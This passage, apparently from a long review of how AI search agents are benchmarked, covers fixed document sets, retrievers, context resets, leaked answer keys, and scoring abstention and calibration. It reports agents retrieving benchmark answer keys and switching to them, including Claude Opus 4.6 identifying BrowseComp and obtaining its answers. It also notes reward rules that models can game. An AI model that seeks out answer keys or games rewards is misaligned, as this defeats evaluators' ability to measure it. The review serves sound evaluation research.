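Differences in set-up may also account for some of the drops. Three of the paper's scores on older benchmarks are identical to scores that *REDSearcher* listed in February: 51.4% and 65.0% for DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and 60.6% for Kimi K2.5 on BrowseComp. The 65.0% came from a run in which the agent could manage its context, for instance by clearing its history when it grew too long. Fan and colleagues did not allow this in their own runs. Some of the scores on older benchmarks may therefore be developers' published results. If so, the drops also reflect a change of scaffold.

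The rankings changed less than the paper suggests. It reports a rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and concludes that a model's rank on an older benchmark does not reliably predict its rank on the new one. The scores in the table give 0.77 instead of 0.74. With only eleven models, one model can change the correlation substantially. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, and without it the correlation is 0.92. The same three models lead on both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the top five or six models are too close to rank with confidence.

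The number of search rounds is another sign that agents rely on memory. On BrowseComp, agents finished a large cluster of questions in very few rounds, as they would if they already suspected the answer and only needed to confirm it. On LiveBrowseComp, that cluster almost disappeared. An evaluator with only the logs of an ordinary run could look for the same cluster, although agents will solve some questions quickly because they are easy.

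A set like this goes out of date quickly. The March 2026 film is new only to models trained before then, and on Braintrust's news questions, the gain from search shrank as models learned about older events. Evaluators have to repeat the closed-book run for every new model, and once the score rises well above 2%, the set has started to test memory again.

### Whether agents should search from memory

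Fan and colleagues consider it a failing when an agent guesses an answer and then checks it. They want benchmarks and training to reward agents that follow the evidence. They worry that an agent that depends on its guesses has no starting point when the facts are outside its knowledge. In the logs, agents whose searches failed often just reworded the previous query.

But people who search well also start from what they know. A librarian who hears a vague description of a novel will think of two or three likely titles and check them. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) builds this approach into an agent called HypoSearch. When a question could lead in more than one direction, the agent writes down several hypotheses, such as candidate names or lines of explanation. It then searches on each in parallel and compares the results, which guards against relying on one bad guess.

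Pagadala and colleagues measured how much a guess helps an agent. They ran two agents on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with no hint, with a wrong answer as a hint, and with the right answer as a hint. The next table shows the results in percent.

| Agent and hint | Correct | Repeated the wrong answer | Gold documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 29 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5, wrong | 26 | 10 | 51.4 |
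| Qwen3.5, right | 46 | – | 57.9 |
| Nemotron, none | 13 | 3 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron, wrong | 19 | 21 | 31.4 |
| Nemotron, right | 34 | – | 35.2 |

A right guess raised the two agents' accuracy by 17 and 21 points and helped both find the gold documents. A wrong guess did not clearly lower accuracy, though it changed which wrong answers they gave. This evidence suggests that starting from a guess is reasonable. The agents also did not hold firmly to the guess. Even with the right answer in the conversation and the supporting documents in the collection, both failed to give that answer more than half the time. Some of those runs ended without a usable answer, but agents that searched mostly to confirm a guess should have done better.

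Two cases from Liu and Zhu show where guessing goes wrong. One question asked for the state bird of a state identified by loose clues, one of which was that it bordered a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to allow an answer outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that did not fit, and answered with a Himalayan pheasant. Kimi K2.6 tested the clues on one American state after another and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird. On a different question, GLM chose one candidate, checked it, and had the answer in 19 rounds, while Kimi tried new guesses for 90 rounds and never found it. Both agents drew on memory, which must have been the source of Kimi's list of states and capitals, but GLM failed on the bird question because it stopped testing its guess.

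An agent can reasonably use memory to decide what to search for, but not as a substitute for evidence. How much memory should count in a score depends on what the agent is for. Someone who wants help with established facts benefits from an agent that knows where to look, so for that person a BrowseComp score should reflect memory too. A company that wants an agent to search its own files, or this week's filings, benefits little from the model's memory. It would learn more from a test such as LiveBrowseComp, or from questions about its own documents that the model gets wrong when it can't look anything up.

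## Controlling the search engine, the effort allowed and leaked answers

GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions in *BrowseComp-Plus* correctly with one search tool and 70.1% with another, although the questions and documents stayed the same. A browsing score therefore depends on the model, the search tool and the limits on how long the agent may work. To compare models, an evaluator has to hold the other two fixed and check that no agent found a copy of the answer key online.

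### A fixed set of documents

BrowseComp comes with questions and answers but no record of the pages that support them. Agents search the live web for those pages, and both the pages and their rankings keep changing. A team mostly from the University of Waterloo replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents, which they released in 2025 and presented as *BrowseComp-Plus* at ACL 2026, a conference on language technology. They built it in three steps:

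1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question together with its answer and asked it to find a page supporting each clue. It returned no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the team could not download all the pages for another 137.
2. Fourteen students checked the evidence for the other 1,005 questions and marked the passages that supported each clue. Where something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left 830 questions.
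3. To add distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and collected up to 100 Google results for each query.

The collection has 100,195 documents. For the average question, about six of them support some part of the answer and about three contain the answer itself. Because the supporting documents are labelled, Fan and colleagues could also remove them in their experiment.

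### Changing only the retriever

The retriever is the part of a search tool that picks documents for a query. BM25, a long-established method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns the query and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can therefore match a description to a page that uses different words. With either retriever, the agent saw the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of the top five documents.

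The table shows each model's accuracy in percent with the two retrievers. All the models date from 2025.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
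| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 22.4 |

The better retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, helped every model but also changed their order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost five points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with BM25, but eight points behind it with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A ranking from one search tool may therefore not hold with another.

GPT-5 recovered 32% of earlier misses, compared with 26% for Sonnet 4. It also needed slightly fewer searches per question (21.7 compared with 23.2).

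When the team skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, its accuracy rose to 93.5%. Annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer the questions it still missed. This tests reading and reasoning under ideal conditions, because the model saw no distractors, but it shows that the low scores came mostly from failing to retrieve the evidence.

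The same experiment helps explain why a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, fell behind GPT-4.1. With all the evidence, Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%, about 10 points below GPT-4.1. When it had to search with the better retriever, it scored only 10.4%, 25 points behind. It searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool. A live-web score would have shown the large gap but not its cause.

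### What the fixed set leaves out

*BrowseComp-Plus* omits 436 of BrowseComp's questions. The team dropped some because scraping failed, which may have little to do with difficulty, and others because o3 or the annotators could not assemble the evidence. The remaining questions may therefore be easier to research, and scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

An agent on the live web has to deal with pages that fail to load, sites with their own search forms, and facts found only in specialist databases. A fixed collection of downloaded text removes most of this work, and the use of 512-token previews removes more of it. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the previews of the gold documents contained the answer. When the team let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

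To test whether the collection was too small, the team also added millions of web pages. They describe the new collection as roughly ten times larger, but the 9.8 million documents they report are nearly a hundred times as many as before. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, so the better retriever's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The team tested only two weak agents this way, so the results give little idea of how large the effect would be for GPT-5.

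*CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, says that live search is realistic, but its changing results make controlled, repeatable tests difficult. Google's FACTS Search compromises by giving every model the same search engine. A fixed collection of documents seems better for choosing between two models, since the live web adds differences unrelated to either model. Finding out whether a product works requires testing it on the web its users will search.

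### Limits, restarts and teams of agents

Agents usually find more when they are allowed to search for longer. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, the small model gpt-oss-20b made about 2 searches per question at low reasoning effort, 14 at medium and 24 at high. With the better retriever, its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.9% and then 34.6%. The second gain was much smaller, although the number of added searches was similar. Higher effort also means more reasoning, which probably accounts for some of both gains.

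Long searches are also limited by the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once, which fills up with the pages the agent has read. Performance may decline well before the window is full. *GLM-5* (2026), the developer's report on the model of that name, describes a substantial loss of accuracy beyond about 100,000 tokens. Scaffolds therefore summarise old material, delete it, or start again.

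*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) measured how much the choice of scaffold matters for GLM-5 on BrowseComp. The model scored 44.6% with ReAct, the standard loop of alternating between reasoning and tool use. It scored 54.2% with a scaffold that kept the latest material and a summary of the rest, and 60.0% with a more elaborate method called FoldAgent. The developer's report gives 75.9% with a scaffold that keeps only recent tool results and clears the whole history when the context grows too long. That run may have differed in other ways too, but a reader who saw only one of these four scores could judge the model anywhere from mediocre to strong for its time.

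*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that clearing its agent's history added 10.6 points to the agent's BrowseComp score. The agent keeps the original question, forgets everything it has found, and continues within its remaining budget. The paper explains that an agent whose context overflows has often chosen a poor plan early on, and a restart lets it choose another. *AgentSwing* (2026) points out that a run with such resets may contain several attempts at the same question. Each attempt has less room and is less likely to reach an answer, but the answers it does reach are more often right.

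A simple calculation shows how resets raise a score. Suppose that one attempt ends with the right answer 30% of the time, ends with a wrong answer 10% of the time, and otherwise runs out of room. If the agent starts again whenever it runs out, and the attempts are independent, then three attempts give

30% × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6²) = 58.8% right answers

The score almost doubles, although the model is no better at any single attempt. The share of wrong answers also rises, from 10% to 19.6%, because the agent has more chances to settle on a wrong answer, but an accuracy score reflects only the increase in correct answers.

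Unlike a pass@4 score, such a score is one a user could get, because the agent decides when to stop without seeing the answer key. Developers can also run attempts in parallel. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compared resets and summaries with running several independent searches and keeping the one with the fewest steps, and concluded that both approaches let a model solve more BrowseComp questions.

Using a team of agents is another way to increase effort. In Anthropic's set-up for Claude Opus 4.6, a coordinating agent has no search tools and can only assign work to other agents, each with its own context window. The team scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 83.7% for the best single agent, which could use up to 10 million tokens. Anthropic reports a larger difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 82.1% for a team and 74.0% for a single agent. Opus's single-agent score is almost ten points higher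 than Sonnet's single-agent score, but less than two points higher than Sonnet's team score.

More effort does not help every model or every kind of question. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved Opus 4.6's results, but Anthropic found that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a larger limit. Pham and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not reliably help with SealQA's misleading search results.

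### Details to publish with a score

Grading can also differ between runs. The GLM-5 team found that BrowseComp scores depended on both the model that judged the answers and the prompt it received, and that open-source judges could be systematically biased. For two scores to be comparable, each should come with at least the following details:

- The version of the question set, and any questions the evaluator left out.
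- The search tool and the date of the run, the number of results per query, and whether the agent could open full pages.
- The reasoning effort and the limits on tokens, steps or tool calls.
- What the scaffold did when the context filled up.
- The number of agents and attempts per question, and how the scaffold chose the final answer.
- The model and prompt that graded the answers.
- The websites the evaluator blocked, how they looked for leaks, and how they scored the leaked questions.

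Running each model at several token limits and reporting the cost of each run gives a better comparison than any single limit, even one applied to every model. A limit of 1 million tokens would not show what Opus 4.6 can do with more, and a limit of 10 million would mostly add cost for a model that cannot use the extra tokens.

### Answer keys on the web

Leaked answers matter because agents sometimes find the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three Perplexity search agents on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They looked for cases where an agent's search results included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. In one example, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the answer key of such a copy, and switched to it.

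According to the paper's summary, this happened on about 3% of questions, but the rate for SimpleQA was lower. The three agents retrieved copies for 52, 48 and 43 of its 4,326 questions (0.99% to 1.20%). Two of the agents answered all of their leaked questions correctly, around 7 points better than on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, partly because the agents already did so well on SimpleQA. Even if the leaks caused the whole difference, they would have added fewer than four correct answers (7% of 52), raising the overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

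On Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had more to gain, the most thorough agent scored over 20 points higher on leaked questions than on the others. Because the leaked questions might have been easier, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is better evidence than the score gap that the copies on Hugging Face helped.

These counts probably miss many leaks, because the check looked only for web addresses containing "huggingface" and the name of the benchmark. It would have missed a copy on a blog. When the researchers restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam fell, so later pages had evidently helped. Some of those pages may have been copies or discussions of the questions, but others may have been ordinary new sources. The agents' search tools also mattered, because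 the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents the team tried almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

### Three levels of leak in medical tests

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three levels of leak:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage* means that the search results include addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites that carry test questions.
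- *Question-context leakage* means that the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the article from which someone wrote it, without the answer.
- *Explicit answer leakage* means that it retrieves the question and its correct answer together.

They detected the first level by checking web addresses against a list of keywords and sites. For the second, they measured the longest stretch of text that a page shared with the question, as a proportion of the question's length. For the third, they used DeepSeek V4 Pro to judge whether the page contained both the question's exact text and the correct answer. On 160 questions that people also labelled, this judge found 83.3% of the explicit leaks and flagged none incorrectly. On another set, people confirmed about 95% of the leaks it flagged.

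The first measure is much less reliable. Its keywords include "question" and "test", so it could flag the address of a web page about a blood test. It flagged 994 of the 2,450 difficult ten-option questions in MedXpertQA, but the judge found explicit leaks for only 23 of them.

The main experiment tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full logs can be inspected, on six medical benchmarks. The table counts every question with an explicit leak, whether or not the agent also retrieved the question's context separately.

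| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit leaks | Share leaked (%) | Accuracy on leaked questions (%) | Accuracy on all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7 | 97.1 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 | 7.7 | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3 | 94.9 | 87.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9 | 73.9 | 40.6 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 | 2.0 | 100 | 24.8 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0 | 88.9 | 76.2 |

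The agent could copy the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. The questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which revision sites and forums reproduce widely.

On MedXpertQA, the agent correctly answered 72.7% of the 22 questions with an explicit leak and no question-context leak. (Including one more question that had both gives the 73.9% in the table.) This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that accuracy exceeded 95% after an explicit leak, however hard the benchmark was. It is still far above the agent's usual accuracy on the set, though the sample is small. The researchers noticed that websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, which can mislead the agent for a few steps and may explain some of the failures.

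The paper's main claim, that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, also needs care. The figure matches the four-point gap on HLE-149, a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of a leak. But the gap could reflect differences between the two sets of questions, because the agent was not run again on the whole set with the leaks removed. The score on 77 questions also has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Only three questions had explicit leaks, so copied answers can account for at most two of the four points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions with no sign of a leak than on the whole set, so the same subtraction gives a negative inflation.

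The explicit leaks in MedMCQA allow a better estimate. The agent answered about 84.7% of the other questions correctly. If it would have done equally well on the leaked questions without the leaks, copying raised its total score by roughly 2.5 points. But the leaked questions may be easier or harder than the others, and only a second run with the leaking pages blocked could settle that.

A high leak rate can have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Since it answered most questions correctly without search, leaked answers could add little to its score.

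### Source pages and answer keys

The three levels do not carry over unchanged to short factual questions. Wang and colleagues treat the article behind a question as a leak because they want to measure medical reasoning, and an agent that finds the article can skip some of that reasoning. When a lookup benchmark such as SimpleQA is used to test search, finding the source page is the intended solution. Reading the answer key is different, because an agent can do it without finding any evidence about the subject.

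An agent called Valyu, which relies on curated sources such as the research database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, the paper's main text gives a leak rate of 78%, but the appendix gives 65 questions out of 100. A doctor who wanted to know what a study had found would also look for the study. Whether finding it counts as contamination depends on whether the test is meant to measure reasoning or searching.

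Han and colleagues define contamination in a way that suits lookup questions better. A page contaminates the search if it gives clues to the answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". By this definition, a page that reproduces OpenAI's sample question with Weghorst's name underneath is a leak. Sky Sports' report of the match between Argentina and the Netherlands also reveals that he scored, but it isn't a leak because it has nothing to do with SimpleQA.

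If an agent finds both pages, its answer doesn't show which one it needed, but rerunning the question with the leaked page blocked can help. In March 2026, Anthropic re-examined its BrowseComp results after improving its search for unintended solutions. It flagged 11 answers from a team of Opus 4.6 agents and reran those questions with the leaks blocked, and the team still answered eight correctly. For Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 answers remained correct. In the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the questions, three for Opus and nine for Sonnet. That lowered the scores by 0.2 and 0.7 points, which is probably too much, since some of those answers might also have been correct in a second run.

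Anthropic also reported that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified BrowseComp and obtained its answers, a case listed in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Evaluators therefore have to read the logs as well as block known copies. For its tests on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic has a second model review every transcript, and people check the ones it flags.

Blocking sites and checking search logs do not reveal whether a model learned the answers in training. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models that have not yet had their final training as assistants) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. A closed-book run can reveal answers learned in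 training, but not leaked answers that the agent finds only by searching.

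## Scoring honesty when the model can search

Controlling the search tool and blocking leaked answers makes a browsing score a better measure of search skill, but not of honesty. To assess honesty, evaluators usually look at how often a model abstains, but an abstention means something different when the model can search.

The natural interpretation of "I don't know" is that a model without tools has recognised a gap in its memory, or that a model with a search engine has recognised that its search failed, but either interpretation can be wrong. A model without tools may decline out of habit. An evaluator can check this by asking again with an instruction to guess, like the one Epoch AI uses. If the model then answers most of the declined questions correctly, it could recall those facts all along. For a model with tools, the search log shows whether it searched and whether the pages it opened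 held the answer. Some models in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* chose "not enough information" without calling the search tool, so their abstentions did not result from a failed search.

### When an answer is worth giving

A scoring rule can make it worthwhile for a model to abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, it can expect the answer to earn

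p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. Plain accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so t is 0 and a guess can never lower the expected score. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which sets t at 0.5. F1 has no fixed threshold, since the confidence above which a guess raises the expected score depends on the model's own score.

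With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with partial recall of the Dutch squad might be 40% sure that Weghorst scored. Its expected score from naming him is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so it should abstain. If it can search, it finds a match report and its confidence rises to, say, 95%. Its expected score from answering is then 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points, which it forgoes if it still abstains.

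When a model can easily find the answer by searching, it has no reason to abstain, so the question no longer tests whether it knows when to abstain. This is true of most SimpleQA questions. Many of the questions that a good system still misses are faulty, so they are poorly suited to testing honesty.

The rule also assumes that the model has been told the penalty. An evaluator testing whether a model can follow a threshold t should state t in the prompt. The evaluator can then repeat the test with a higher t to see whether the model abstains more.

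### Abstentions and wrong answers in FACTS

Cheng and colleagues report abstention rates for both the closed-book test and the search test in Google's FACTS suite. The table lists them with the wrong-answer rate and the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly). The closed-book wrong answers include any replies the grader could not judge. All figures are percentages.

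| Model | Closed-book: abstained | Closed-book: wrong | Closed-book: hallucination rate | Search: abstained | Search: wrong | Search: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 67.6 | 16.4 | 20 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9 | 34.9 | 95 | 12.6 | 23.5 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4 | 22.2 | 94 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 70 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 59 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 14.0 | 55.5 | 80 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 37 |

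All 15 models in the results gave fewer wrong answers on the search test, but seven abstained more often and eight less often. GPT-5 mini had declined two-thirds of the closed-book questions, so its abstention rate had plenty of room to fall once it could look things up. Gemini 2.5 Pro had declined almost none, and its abstention rate rose.

A model's wrong-answer rate can fall even if the model gets no better at admitting failure. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell from 16.4% to 9.6% because it failed on far fewer questions, but when it did fail, it was more likely than before to give a wrong answer. It was the only one of the 15 models with a higher hallucination rate on the search test.

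Applying the threshold rule with t at 0.75 changes the ranking. On the search test, GPT-5 mini averages 0.39 points per question and GPT-5 averages 0.38, although GPT-5's share of correct answers is almost ten percentage points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages −0.07, so a user for whom a wrong answer is that harmful would do slightly better with a model that never answered. Nobody told the models about such a penalty, so these averages reflect their default behaviour rather than how well they could follow the rule.

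None of this isolates the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions. A model may be able to generate a plausible name when asked closed-book who played harmonica on a song, but no plausible answer to a question built from a chain of obscure facts. That difference alone could produce more abstentions.

### Questions that have no answer

A second problem with FACTS is that all its questions have answers, as do those in SimpleQA and BrowseComp. Abstaining may be justified by what the model found, but the model always misses a correct answer it could have given. A model that never abstains can therefore get a perfect score if it searches well enough, and the benchmark doesn't test what it does when there is no answer to find. A set of only unanswerable questions wouldn't work either, since a model that declines everything would score 100%. A test of justified abstention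 needs both kinds of question, and the model must not be able to tell them apart by their style.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set like this at Apple and Duke University. It has just under 1,200 questions, about half of them unanswerable, in three categories:

- Some ask about things that nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup.
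- Some rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay.
- Some leave out necessary information, such as what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the American state.

The team paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. They ran nine models on the whole set without search, then let each model search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. A language model judged the replies and counted a request for clarification or an essential caveat as an abstention. On 100 replies to unanswerable questions, its judgments matched a human annotator's 84% of the time.

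With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the share on which they abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper describes these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, but those are relative changes, not percentage points.)

Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small open model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. On questions about things nobody knows, these eight showed no decline, averaging 63.1% without search and 63.5% with it. Their abstention rate fell by about four points in each of the other two categories, where the model had to notice a flaw in the question itself.

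That pattern makes sense. No page names the winner of a match that has not taken place, but there are plenty of pages about Georgia, and a model that reads about Tbilisi may answer without asking which Georgia the user meant. Answering "Tbilisi" may not be dishonest, since many people would make the same assumption, and this category tests helpfulness as much as honesty. Models also abstained least in this category, at 27.7% without search and 22.0% with it.

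o4-mini got slightly worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions when it was allowed more searches. Its abstention rate on them fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with a limit of 19, while its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches. Letting it reason for longer made almost no difference to abstention, which was 46.6% at low effort and 45.4% at high effort.

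Xie and colleagues also classified the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. When all the relevant documents indicated that the question had no answer, six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the same models abstained 16% to 20% of the time. What the models read may not explain all of this gap, because the questions in the two groups differ. If a question attracts only articles about an unsolved problem, a model may recognise it as unanswerable without reading them. In a more direct test, the team wrote ten documents for each question stating that it had no answer and added them to the collection. Abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, though many of those documents may have ranked too low for the models to see.

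Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than turning search on. Telling the six models that abstaining was acceptable raised their average abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, and showing them examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. A ten-point difference between two published abstention rates could therefore come entirely from the prompts. GPT-4o-mini abstained less on an unanswerable question when the earlier questions in the same conversation had all been answerable, so evaluators should start a new conversation for each question.

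Questions that look reasonable but have no answer are harder for a search agent than questions about tiger eggs, which a person can easily recognise as unanswerable. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) made 25 such questions for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* by taking questions that had answers and changing one condition, such as a date, so that nothing satisfied all the conditions. An evaluator could do the same to the question about the novelist by moving her first book to a different decade, but it would be difficult to prove that no other novelist fits the altered clues. The researchers checked by hand that the available evidence did not yield an answer, but they could have missed a rare match, just as BrowseComp-ZH's writers missed valid alternative answers. Removing the supporting documents from a fixed collection, as Fan and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the evaluator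 knows what the agent cannot find.

### Confidence after a search

The threshold rule helps only if a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, a property called *calibration*. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will give it at any threshold up to 95%. OpenAI's models were overconfident on SimpleQA without tools, and searching may make this worse.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three conditions. The model answered from memory, then with a search tool and instructions for using it, and finally after further training in how to search. For the questions the model got wrong in all three conditions, the paper compared its stated confidence across them.

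| Condition | Natural Questions: accuracy (%) | Natural Questions: confidence when wrong (%) | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 15.5 | 87.9 | 18.7 | 85.9 |
| Search, with instructions | 34.3 | 90.1 | 22.4 | 91.1 |
| Search, with training | 43.1 | 94.8 | 27.4 | 96.7 |

Search more than doubled the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, but it also raised its confidence in the answers it still got wrong. By contrast, on a set of mathematics problems, the model's confidence in its wrong answers fell from 97.1% without a tool that runs code to 89.0% after training with one.

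Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something, and the model may become more confident in its answer just because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The model was also badly overconfident before it had any tools. Its confidence in wrong answers averaged 87.9%, so with t at 0.75 it would already have given most of them.

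Kale reports a similar effect in four commercial models, but his figures are weak evidence. He measured *expected calibration error*, which groups replies by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. With search on, it rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and he attributes the rise to overconfidence. But GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so even if it had claimed certainty about every answer, overconfidence could have produced an error of at most 0.093. The other three models' errors are also larger than overconfidence could produce. The paper's counts of how GPT-5's answers changed when it searched also imply a closed-book accuracy of at most 47%, not the reported 75.5%, so tool gains calculated from the paper's accuracy figures are doubtful too.

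A low calibration error can also be misleading, because better search reduces it without making the model any better at recognizing its mistakes. Xuan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent answered 34.8% of SimpleQA Verified correctly when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 76.2% when it searched the live web. A model that claimed 95% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 0.60 at the lower accuracy and 0.19 at the higher one, but in both cases users couldn't use its stated confidence to decide which answers to doubt.

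Training can improve calibration more directly. Xuan and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the model's confidence and that score. Calibration error on SimpleQA Verified fell from 0.610 to 0.027, but accuracy also fell, from 34.8% to 21.2%. Under this reward, any answer given with zero confidence scores 0, whether right or wrong, so a model can avoid a penalty by answering badly and reporting zero confidence.

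The team then changed the reward so that every correct answer earned at least 1 point and no wrong answer earned more than 0. Higher confidence raised the reward for correct answers and lowered it for wrong ones. This reduced the calibration error to 0.192 and raised accuracy slightly, to 36.6%. Calibration error fell by similar proportions in two other small models, with almost no change in accuracy. All three models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

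### Training an agent to abstain

Most training for search agents rewards a correct answer and gives nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so the agent has no reason to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward r for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with confidence p then earns p on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than r. This is the threshold rule on a different scale. Subtracting r from each reward and dividing by 1 − r gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −r ÷ (1 − r) for a wrong answer, so r corresponds to t.

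A fixed reward for abstaining can teach a model to decline almost every question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. When they started from the ordinary model, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led it to decline 99.9% of the questions. Declining is much easier to learn than searching, and a model that declines everything never receives the higher reward that searching would bring. This did not happen when the researchers first trained the model on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching successfully.

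AWA-RL adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. It first estimates the chance p that an ordinary trained agent answers the question correctly, then sets the reward at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on a question that the agent gets right 5% of the time and only 0.02 on one that it gets right 90% of the time. The method also lowers this reward during training if the model abstains too often and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

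All agents in the table had the preliminary training. The first four columns of figures are percentages averaged over three question sets, and the last column uses the threshold rule with t = 0.75.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | F1 | Average score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 55.6 | −0.76 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 55.3 | −0.33 |
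| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 0.03 |
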